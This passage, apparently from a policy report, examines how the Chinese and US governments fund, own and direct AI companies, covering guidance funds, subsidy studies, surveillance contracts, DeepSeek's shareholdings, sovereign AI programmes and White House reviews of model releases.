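Sceptics can answer that a head start in AI doesn't last. If better methods keep cutting compute needs at the recent pace, a rival could match a two-year-old system with an eighth of the original compute. So after the takeover, the government would have to keep improving the lab's systems, which depends on staff who can resign. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb had less reason to leave, because they had fled Hitler's Europe and no company was offering them a fortune to do the same work elsewhere.

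None of the six programmes began with the seizure of a leading private company, so they can't settle this argument. A takeover would probably remove the obstacles that come from starting late, such as having too few computers or receiving machines that are already obsolete. It would not prevent rivalry between ministries or changes of minister, and officials could still reorganise even the world's best lab eight times in ten years.

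## Fund records and statistical studies of current state programmes

China's government guidance funds have made more than 20,000 investments in AI firms, enough for economists to compare firms that received state money with firms that did not, whereas a historian of Strategic Computing or OGAS has a single programme to explain. Fund records and interviews also show how the money reaches a company and what conditions come with it.

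### From a national fund to a start-up

In 2025 China's planning agency and finance ministry launched a national venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion). Its money goes first to three regional funds, which cover the Beijing area, the Yangtze delta around Shanghai and the southern coast around Shenzhen. The regional funds invest in sub-funds, typically run by private venture firms, that buy shares in start-ups. Wang's account of this route draws on fund data and several weeks of interviews in China with investors, financial advisers, start-up employees and former staff of state companies.

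The chain is meant to draw on regional and private managers, who should know an industry better than a ministry does, and to bring in new money at each level. Officials want the 100 billion yuan to attract a trillion more from regional governments and private investors. Guidance funds usually invest indirectly. Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of the funds' money and 82% of their transactions went through intermediate funds.

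Private managers who invest guidance fund money are not entirely free to choose the companies. In a typical guidance fund, a government agency makes the investment decisions and keeps a veto. Wang reports that even when the state fund only invests in someone else's fund, the state fund's managers may insist on approving each deal or pick the companies themselves.

Guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, long enough for a chip designer or a robot maker to do years of research before earning a profit. But by the time the money reaches a company, the investors usually want results within three to five years. This is partly because local officials change posts every three to five years, so they favour projects that will show progress before their next review. Many also require companies to put some of the money back into the local economy, which can lead companies to choose visible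 short-term projects over longer-term research.

Private managers add a buy-back clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a date for its stock-market listing or a target for revenue or valuation. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain one, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. For example, if a fund pays 10 million yuan for a stake at simple interest of 8% a year and the company fails to list within five years, the company owes the fund 14 million yuan, probably at a time when it has little cash. A founder who can't pay may be put on a national debtor blacklist.

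Ordinary venture capital works because a few enormous successes pay for many failures. A buy-back clause makes the investment more like a loan, so a founder has good reason to choose a product that will sell soon over one that might fail. Guidance from China's highest court has added to the pressure by giving investors only six months to use the clause once a company misses its target. However, the 80% figure covers all sectors, and the three-to-five-year horizon is Wang's judgement from interviews with unnamed people. A lab with a rich parent company or eager investors competing for its shares could presumably get better terms.

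### Why state money took over

Foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8% of all Chinese venture investment in 2018, but only about 20% in 2023. Funds that raise money in dollars accounted for nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025. In August 2023, the United States issued an order restricting investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. By the time it took effect in January 2025, many firms had already left or split off their Chinese business.

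Beijing itself drove away much of the private money. Its 2018 rules on asset management cut off the largest domestic source of private funding. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive behaviour, then acted against other internet companies and forced the ride-hailing firm DiDi to leave the New York Stock Exchange. A dispute with Washington over auditing also made American listings risky for Chinese companies. Investors thus lost their usual way of selling shares at a profit and had less reason to invest.

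*How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. This increase does not necessarily mean that they committed more money. Their share would have risen by the same amount if their commitments had stayed constant and those of all other investors had fallen by about 58%.

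State funding rose at the national level. The semiconductor fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, and the national AI fund followed in January 2025, days after the United States tightened its chip controls. Over the same period, central and local governments slowed their creation of local guidance funds, from an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018 to only about 115 a year after that. RAND finds that tighter local budgets have also left officials less discretion since about 2021. The state's dominance therefore comes partly from new national funds and partly from the disappearance of other investors.

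### How a signal from Beijing becomes a rush

Beijing announces its priorities through set phrases in five-year plans and reports of high-level meetings. Provinces and cities rewrite their funds' mandates to match, private investors move money into the same fields, and founders start companies there.

Local officials have stronger reasons to follow central policy than they once did. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million government documents. Local officials used to win promotion by inventing policies that worked, but since 2013 the system has rewarded them for strictly enforcing central policy. An official whose investment fails has less to explain if it was in an approved industry that many others also backed. Private investors seem to make similar choices. AI firms received 23% of the money that guidance funds invested and 21%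 of what private funds invested, though both groups may simply have seen the same opportunity.

After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese developers rushed to build language models. By mid-2023 China had at least 130, roughly 40% of the world total, and many were nearly identical. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the competition a significant waste of resources, "particularly computing power". Many of these developers have since shut down, moved into other businesses or raised money at a lower valuation.

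Roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed or deregistered in two years, which some people also cite as evidence of a bubble. About 1.4 million Chinese companies have an AI-related term in their registered business description. If the two counts use similar definitions, fewer than 6% closed in two years, which would be a low failure rate for young technology firms.

Data centres are better evidence of waste. Chinese governments and companies proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. A national plan was supposed to steer computing work to western provinces with cheap power, but many of the projects were elsewhere. Many finished centres have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. The construction cost per hour of computing used is four times as high in a centre running at 25% of capacity as in one running at full capacity.

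China's labs were short of computing power while capacity in data centres sat idle. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese AI policy, criticises how inefficiently chips reach companies. A lab training a frontier system needs a very large number of chips linked together, so ten half-empty centres with a few thousand chips each are little help.

The latest rush is into humanoid robots. The industry ministry named them a potentially disruptive technology in November 2023, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. Start-ups in robotics and related fields raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds in the first nine months of 2025.

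The best-known failure in chips is HSMC, a Wuhan venture that promised a 128 billion yuan factory in 2017. It ran out of money and dismissed its remaining staff in 2021 without having sold a chip. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* also mentions widespread corruption and waste in the state semiconductor funds, though it argues that Beijing has since changed its approach. But the first round of the national semiconductor fund backed SMIC, now China's leading chip manufacturer, and the memory maker YMTC, so it would be misleading to judge the policy by either HSMC or SMIC alone.

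*Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, by Fang, Li and Lu, uses language models to extract the target industries and policy tools from two decades of government documents, then links them to data on firms. The results support the complaint about crowding. Firms had lower revenue, profits and productivity in cities that copied other cities' industrial policies, according to *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study. The copying may not be the whole cause. More developed cities with stronger administrations were better at choosing industries that suited them, so the cities that copied may already have been worse places to do business.

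### The electric-car precedent

China's electric-car industry went through the same cycle earlier. Some 500 ventures started between 2015 and 2019 with help from subsidies, tax breaks and easy licences. About 400 of them closed when the government began withdrawing subsidies and competition intensified in 2020. The survivors had cut their costs so far that they could undersell foreign rivals. In 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars and Tesla sold 1.64 million. Analysts expect only 15 of the 129 remaining electric and hybrid brands to be financially viable by 2030.

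Four out of five ventures failed, but China still produced BYD, the world's largest seller of electric vehicles, so the Chinese system does not simply fail. Wang concludes that it earns poor returns on capital but is remarkably effective at building an industry.

World leadership in an industry doesn't prove that the money was well spent. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur studied Chinese shipbuilding subsidies and found large gains in output and world market share, but little gain in long-term profits or innovation. Related welfare calculations suggested that the costs exceeded the benefits. A government that wants shipyards or AI for strategic reasons may accept such a loss, so waste is only weak evidence that Beijing will stop paying.

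Early signs in AI resemble those in the car industry. Competition among Chinese developers cut the price of using a model by more than 90%. Customers of China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. In February 2026, Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models from many developers.

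The car industry precedent is a better guide to how widely people will use Chinese models than to whether those models will be the best. A car maker can sell millions of cars without making the world's most advanced one. Car makers could also get enough batteries and steel, whereas Chinese labs can't buy enough advanced chips at any price, and money from guidance funds can't quickly change that. RAND's *Full Stack* reached a similar judgement in 2025. It attributed most of the growth in Chinese AI to private firms, said state support had helped them, and expected China to remain at least a close second.

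### State investors and the firms they choose

The guidance funds tend to pick weaker firms than private investors do. Beraja and colleagues measured a firm's output by the number of AI programs it had registered. At the time of investment, firms chosen by private funds had produced, on average, three times as much software as those chosen by state funds. By the end of 2023, the state-backed firms had increased their software output by around 500%, growing faster than the privately backed firms.

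A firm that starts small can have a higher growth rate than a larger firm while adding less output. If a state-backed firm grows by 500%, from 10 programs to 60, and a privately backed firm grows by 300%, from 30 to 120, the state-backed firm has added 50 programs and the privately backed firm 90. As in this example, the privately backed firms in the study still produced more software overall. Both groups did better than firms without venture funding, which is evidence against the view that state funds mostly reward officials' friends.

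The study doesn't establish how much of the growth the money caused. Fund managers may have picked firms that were about to grow anyway. Firms grew more when the fund had its headquarters in the same province, which could mean local managers choose firms better or help them more afterwards. The number of registered programs is also a poor measure of quality, because a minor update to a photo filter can count the same as a frontier system.

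Of the AI firms that received both state and private investment, 71% got the state money first. The economists suggest that private investors treat a state investment as a sign of official favour, which is valuable where policy is hard to predict. Private money was more likely to follow when a state fund had bought shares in a company directly than when its money had arrived through other funds, and this effect was strongest for firms with little software to show. That pattern fits the economists' explanation better than the possibility that state funds simply invest at an earlier stage. However, private investors may be responding to a company's connections, and the economists don't rule out corruption.

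The funds do seem to fill one gap left by private venture firms, which cluster in rich coastal provinces. Guidance funds are spread across the country in much the same way as AI firms. This matters because China restricts where people may settle, so a talented founder in a poor province can't always move to where the investors are. Start-ups also seem to do worse when a wholly government-owned firm manages the investment, according to *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021), a review of earlier research. If so, the long chain of private managers has some benefits, even though those managers are impatient.

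### Police contracts, data and surveillance

Governments can also help AI firms by buying from them. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines facial recognition, where a firm that works for the police can train its software on footage from street cameras. The paper matches nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms.

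Firms that win police contracts are probably better than firms that don't, so a simple comparison of the two would exaggerate the benefit. The economists instead compared firms that had all won a police contract. Some had won their first one in an area with many cameras per resident, and others in an area with few:

Effect of extra data = (rise in output after a data-rich contract) − (rise in output after a data-poor contract)

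The estimates also adjust for each firm's normal output and for trends that affected all firms. Data-rich contracts led to about 1.9 extra commercial products over three years, or 20.2% of what the firms had made before the contract. Allowing for sampling error, the increase was probably between 0.8 and 2.9 products. The firms also made 2.9 more products for government customers, a rise of 51.9%.

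The two groups had developed at the same pace before their contracts, which makes it more plausible that the data caused the difference. But firms with data-poor contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years, so the extra data accounts for only roughly a quarter of the rise after a data-rich contract. The rest may reflect money, reputation or growth that would have happened anyway. The software that sorted products by type of customer was right only 72% of the time in tests, so some of the "commercial" products were probably meant for governments. Stricter sorting rules gave similar results.

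*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), by the same group, combined the contracts with records of political unrest to study why the police were buying. The records covered 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. Police forces bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. A common cause, such as a local economic boom, might have explained both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers also used weather that makes protest more likely but has no obvious direct effect on what software the police buy. This method gave similar results.

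The technology also appeared to reduce unrest. Weather that normally encouraged protest led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition, while AI purchases by other public bodies did not have this effect. Within two years of a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and had become three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts did not do worse as a result.

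These results describe a loop in which unrest leads to police purchases, the purchases improve the firms' products, and better products help the police prevent unrest. But the researchers inferred the political motive from the timing of the contracts. The records of unrest come from news reports, so if police forces that bought more surveillance also suppressed more news, some of the apparent calm is unrest that went unreported. The researchers also say that surveillance is not the main source of either China's stability or its progress in AI.

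The results probably do not carry over to language models. Hardly anyone except the police has a city's worth of camera footage, whereas a private lab can collect most of its training text from the internet. State data would probably matter more for models trained on medical or industrial records.

### Cash subsidies and productivity

The most discouraging evidence concerns cash grants. Since 2007 companies on China's stock exchanges have had to report the direct subsidies they receive. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, collected these reports up to 2018, by which time the yearly total had grown from $4 billion to $29 billion. To measure productivity, they estimated how much each firm would normally sell given its inputs:

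log(sales) = a + b × log(workers) + c × log(assets) + d × log(materials) + productivity

The productivity term is higher for a firm that sells more than others in its industry with the same workers, assets and materials. More productive firms received less subsidy, and firms' productivity growth slowed after they received the money. Stanford SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, which summarises the study, calls these declines modest and adds that a firm's size was by far the strongest predictor of how much it got. Subsidies labelled as support for research or new equipment also had no statistically significant positive effect on productivity growth, the economists wrote for VoxChina. Employment rose when firms received a subsidy and fell back a year later, perhaps because they hired people temporarily to qualify.

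Interviews with company managers and consultants suggest why a research grant might not lead to research. Many firms hire brokers who find suitable programmes, fill in the forms and take a percentage of the grant. The firm then carries on with its existing plans, and its managers may barely know what the grant was for.

Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive, and the direction of causation is uncertain. A city that fears layoffs may subsidise a firm because it is already declining, in which case the decline would have continued without the grant. The data also exclude cheap loans, tax breaks and state purchases of shares, so the study doesn't test guidance funds.

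Small firms might use grants better than large listed ones, but the evidence on a Chinese innovation fund for small technology firms is contradictory. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched firms that received grants with similar firms that didn't, and found gains in patents, sales of new products and exports. Furman and two colleagues used the fund's internal records to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a grant, and found no benefit for patents, survival or later venture funding. Firms close to a cut-off are nearly identical apart from the grant, so this comparison is usually more reliable than matching, but it measures the grant's effect only on borderline applicants. *Picking 'winners' in China* (Howell, 2017) found that subsidies encouraged innovation in higher-technology industries but still reduced firms' economic performance.

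The results on state share purchases look better than those on cash grants, including in Fang and colleagues' data, which Stanford FSI's *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China’s Industrial Policy* summarises. Cash and land subsidies were associated with more new firms and more investment, while research support, industrial clusters and state share purchases had stronger links to productivity growth. One plausible reason is that an investor who owns shares loses money if the company does badly, while an official who has paid out a grant usually doesn't. The comparison shows only correlations, and different kinds of firm receive different kinds of help.

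Most of this evidence predates the present generation of AI. The subsidy data end in 2018, the police contracts in 2019, and the venture data in 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. None of these studies isolates the frontier labs, which are too few for this kind of statistical analysis. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, agree with other economists that much about Chinese industrial policy remains unstudied, and attribute this partly to its complicated design. Beraja and colleagues leave open whether the innovation was worth the $184 billion that guidance funds invested. Answering that would require estimating what the same firms would have done without the money and what else the government could have bought with it.

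### Announced and working programmes in other countries

Dependent states have launched their own programmes under the name of sovereign AI. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China, listed 184 projects in mid-2026. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 67 countries with at least one project, but 40% of them have only one.

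Investment is concentrated in far fewer countries than projects are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the top ten countries for about 90%. These totals combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, so a country can rank high in the index by announcing a large plan.

The Emirati programme has the widest gap between reported funding and visible computing hardware. The country has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Private investors put in only $4 billion between 2013 and 2025, according to The National's *UAE among top nations in AI adoption and talent retention* (2026), so this is overwhelmingly a state effort. A country profile, *United Arab Emirates*, cautions that precise figures aren't public. Money invested abroad may also do little for computing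 capacity at home. One working project is a government cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and a listed budget of $3.54 billion. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a large cluster, 4,000 chips would cost between $120 million and $200 million, or about 5% of the budget, so the rest must be for other things or for chips that haven't arrived.

Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion on data centres with 2,200 megawatts of capacity. This capacity would power 12 to 17 clusters of 100,000 chips, enough to rival a major American developer if HUMAIN builds it all and the US government licenses the chips. Woodward and Rogoyski list American technology rules and the difficulty of carrying out the plan as risks.

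The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI and to support four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 chips each. Even if all five were running today, they would have fewer chips in total than the American site Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. The European projects listed in the index so far are much smaller. They include a €25 million extension of a French supercomputer with 112 AI chips, which is in operation, and a $97 million health-research facility in Spain, which is in development.

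The Indian government set itself easier targets and has met more of them. India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country, and in February 2026 it presented two finished models, Sarvam and Param2, at a summit in Delhi. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts India, which has a large pool of talent but a modest income, with the Emirates, which have capital but few people. India is also looking for outside capital, and Emirati money is paying for one of its supercomputers.

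Japan is harder to judge because its disclosed total is large but its aims are modest. It wants domestic models and computing power to fall back on while staying in the global supply chain. Chatham House describes Japan's approach as centred on economic productivity, with Nvidia as a partner.

Russia can't follow that route, because Western sanctions prevent it from legally buying advanced chips. One of its main developers is Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank. The Russian government therefore has more formal power over Sberbank than the US government has over any American lab, but Sberbank hasn't produced a model near the top of the international rankings.

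Most sovereign AI projects depend on American companies. About 63% disclose a foreign partner, down from 69% in April 2026, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. The 37% that disclose no foreign partner may still depend on foreign companies. For example, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained a 519-billion-parameter Korean model from scratch for a government programme. The index lists only Korean partners for the project, but the consortium used up to 1,536 Nvidia chips.

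About 40% of the model projects now start from scratch instead of adapting a foreign open-weight model, partly because governments fear losing access. All of these models are far behind the frontier. Two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. They can still be good enough for a particular job. Officials in the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version translates them better than Meta's open-weight Llama Scout.

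## Laws and orders by which China and the United States direct AI companies

A government's say over a company need not depend on how much money it has invested. China's national AI fund owns about 0.28% of DeepSeek, too little to swing any ordinary vote, but officials reportedly decide whether the company's leading staff may go abroad.

Some of the evidence for these powers comes from journalists' anonymous sources, who may well be right, but outsiders can't check their claims. The table gives the best evidence for each power and shows whether it is an anonymous report, the text of a law or order, or a case in which officials used the power.

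| Lever | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in labs | Used: 0.28% of DeepSeek | Proposed: 5% of OpenAI, or half of the largest AI firms |
| Foreign investment | Used: order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus | In force: limits on American investment in Chinese AI |
| Staff travel | Reported by unnamed sources: approval for trips abroad | None known |
| Release of models | In force: filing before a public launch | Used: a request, without legal force, that delayed GPT-5.6 |
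| Military and intelligence access | On paper: duty to assist intelligence work | Used: exclusion of Anthropic from defence work |

### A 0.28% stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek refused outside money for years and relied on the profits of its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. In June 2026 it raised about 50 billion yuan. Liang himself put in about 20 billion, though many people had expected the state semiconductor fund to lead the round, as Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. All the other investors except the national AI fund had to join a limited partnership that Liang manages, where they have no votes and may not sell for five years. The national AI fund bought shares in DeepSeek itself, with votes and no ban on selling. The technology news site The Information reported these terms, as cited in The Standard's *China's DeepSeek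 closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, but Reuters could not verify them.

The national fund holds about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to the company registry figure reported in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, told its stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek. That implies a value of 350.88 billion yuan (about US$52 billion) for the whole company, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, whose title uses Singapore dollars. At that price, the national fund's stake would have cost about 980 million yuan.

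In October DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan from investors including some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. A month later 31 investors joined a second partnership, which holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. Liang's company cut its stake in this partnership from 83.33% to 0.0001% but is still the managing partner, according to 凤凰网's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). A managing partner normally casts the partnership's votes, so Liang can probably vote about a sixth of DeepSeek's shares through this partnership, even though he has almost no money in it.

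State-owned investors supplied 27% of the October money, compared with 2% in June, according to The Information's figures, as relayed by 凤凰网, but the registry suggests that the state is not taking over DeepSeek. Tencent reportedly put in 10 billion yuan and holds 9.5653% of the new partnership, so the partnership represents about 104.5 billion yuan, one billion less than the round. The national AI fund reportedly contributed one billion, so it probably bought its shares directly again while everyone else invested through Liang's partnership. On those assumptions, state-owned investors have paid for roughly 5% of DeepSeek over both rounds and control less than half a per cent of the votes. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the partnership belongs to the October round.

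These percentages are a poor measure of Beijing's power over the company, because officials don't need a shareholder vote to block a foreign buyer, hold up a chip import or keep the founder in the country. The stake may still be useful to both sides, since a shareholder can ask to see the accounts and private investors treat state money as a sign of favour. The fund also got terms that no other investor got, which is revealing, though either the fund or Liang could have had reasons to want a state shareholder with privileges.

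### Proposals for public ownership in the United States

The Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate that Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. It owns about a tenth of the chip maker Intel. Stakes in the leading AI labs have only been proposed, and the best-known proposal came from OpenAI. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had offered Washington 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Sam Altman had first raised the idea in early 2025, and he wanted the other leading developers to give equal stakes, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*. The talks were very preliminary. The government bought into Intel under the CHIPS Act, but a deal with the labs would probably need a new act of Congress,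 as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* points out.

Senator Sanders's bill would impose a tax that puts half the stock of the largest AI firms into a public fund. The fund would have votes and seats on the firms' boards, which could give it a say in what they train. Three days after Sanders announced the bill, President Trump told reporters that public stakes in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned that morning that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government and could leave America with a Chinese-style social credit system.

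The best argument against even a small stake is that it creates a conflict of interest. While the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its strongest models, OpenAI was offering it shares. An owner of OpenAI stock has a reason to approve OpenAI's models with little scrutiny and to delay those of a rival that has given it nothing. Altman's plan for equal stakes in every lab would reduce the incentive to delay rivals, but not the incentive to approve models too easily. Critics also ask why a government that wants the public to share in the profits doesn't tax them instead, which would raise money without making the regulator an owner.

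In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the labs may never earn a lasting profit, because frontier models are very expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly behind. They propose that, if investors give up on the labs, the government should nationalize each company and split it in two. The research side would become a national laboratory answerable to Congress, and the data centres would operate like a public electricity or water utility.

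The condition in Schneier and Sanders's title matters because the companies' finances differ. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, while Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $47 billion a year by May and it was on course for its first profitable quarter. The plan is weakest on pay, because it would put researchers on civil-service salaries and let anyone who objects work elsewhere, although the researchers are most of what the government would be acquiring. A market crash would leave them fewer places to go, at least in the United States. The plan also promises "democratic control", but the voters would be American, so for users in France or India a public OpenAI would be an agency of a foreign government.

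### Foreign buyers and investors

Manus, a start-up founded in China, makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for users. It dissolved its Chinese company, moved its core team to Singapore and set up a new holding structure there and in the Cayman Islands. Meta then bought it for about $2 billion. In April 2026 China's planning agency ordered the two sides to undo the deal. *The Manus Decision* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the order as the first publicly confirmed use of China's security review of foreign investment to undo a cross-border AI deal.

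The agency probably chose that procedure because export controls would not have worked. China's list of controlled technologies didn't cover language models or agents at the time, and export controls don't let officials reverse a completed sale. The security review rules, in force since January 2021, give them that power and cover "important information technology" in general. Officials considered where the engineers had developed the technology and disregarded where the company was registered. The rules can apply to a foreign investor who doesn't take over a company, since "material influence" over its staff, finances or technology may be enough.

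How well such an order works abroad depends on the parties' remaining ties to China, such as a founder's parents or a buyer's suppliers. A founder with no family there could perhaps ignore the order if the buyer also did no business there. Bloomberg reports in *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) that Beijing also responded to the Manus sale by moving to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms.

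US limits on investment in Chinese technology, in force since January 2025, prohibit some deals and require investors to report others. Their effect is hard to see because it is mostly to keep investors from making deals at all. A federal committee also reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and the president can order a buyer to sell even after the deal has closed.

Morgan Lewis argues that the two governments' rules reinforce each other. To satisfy Washington, American investors pressed start-ups with Chinese origins to move their staff abroad, close their Chinese companies and stop serving Chinese customers. Officials in Beijing could see these steps as removing technology that Chinese universities and public money had helped create. When Beijing then claims authority over a company that has left, American officials have a reason to treat the company as still Chinese. The firm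 sells advice on such deals, so it has some interest in making them look difficult. The Manus order supports its account of how Beijing responds, but its account of how American officials would react is a prediction.

### Permission to travel

Chinese officials have long required nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies to get permission before going abroad. Earlier in 2026 they extended the requirement to top AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September they had begun telling some of these staff that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. All of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and they didn't know whether every affected employee's family would need approval. The industry ministry did not respond to questions. Rules on exit bans also took effect on 15 September and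 apply in cases ranging from criminal investigations to suspected breaches of technological security.

If the reports are right, these travel restrictions are probably the strongest means of influence that either government has over a frontier lab. A lab can find new investors, but it can't quickly replace the people who know how its models work, and a founder who needs officials' approval for a family holiday has a reason to please them in everything else. The policy may also push young engineers with ambitions abroad to leave before they become important enough for officials to stop them.

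The US government has no comparable system for the staff of private labs. Employees with security clearances must report foreign travel, but most researchers don't need a clearance. Researchers can also resign and publicly explain why. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement in July asking Washington to support an international effort to develop tools to pace the technology.

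### Filing, review and political content

Under Chinese rules from 2023, a company must file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering it to the general public. The service's output must also reflect "core socialist values". The rules don't apply to models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public in China, so a lab could build a powerful system for its own use without filing anything under them. The regulator therefore has strong control over what Chinese users can read but much less over what labs train.

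The closest American rule on political content applies only to AI that the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, one of three orders described in Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It barred agencies from buying AI that "has been infused with partisan bias", in the president's words as reported by CIO Dive. A company that ignores the order can still sell to everyone else. But training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a developer that wants federal contracts may adjust the model that everyone uses. Officials of the governing party also decide what counts as partisan, a power similar to that of Chinese censors but much smaller.

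The United States has mostly controlled the release of models through requests. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to test their models and report to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, as described in Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. In May 2026 Trump postponed a broader order on the day he was due to sign it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and industry leaders, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

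Trump signed the narrower version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It tells agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily submit such a model for government review before their other trusted partners get it, and officials may help choose those partners. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it sets up extensive official processes. A security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* argues that a president can't legally go further without Congress.

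Within weeks, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. Altman told his staff that complying was the best way to get to a wide release as soon as possible, The Information reported. The government had to approve each of the roughly 20 initial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* confirmed that the company had limited the launch at the government's request, but said only that it had shared the partners' participation with officials. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

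OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, about two weeks later, after more government testing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that an unnamed source said the administration had approved the release, while a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI waited even though no law required it to. Earlier that June, an order restricting foreign users had taken Anthropic's best models off the market, so OpenAI's managers knew what officials could do to a company they considered uncooperative.

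It is now harder to find out how often the US government reviews AI models. The White House finished its review framework by the beginning of August but has kept it confidential, and neither the government nor companies have to disclose reviews. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model for review.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six leading AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised controls to monitor their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump,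 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't provide for a government auditor or a common way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls and convene the board committees by 31 January 2027. A company that missed a date would break no law, but it would displease the administration, which can ask for another delay.

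### Military use and compulsion

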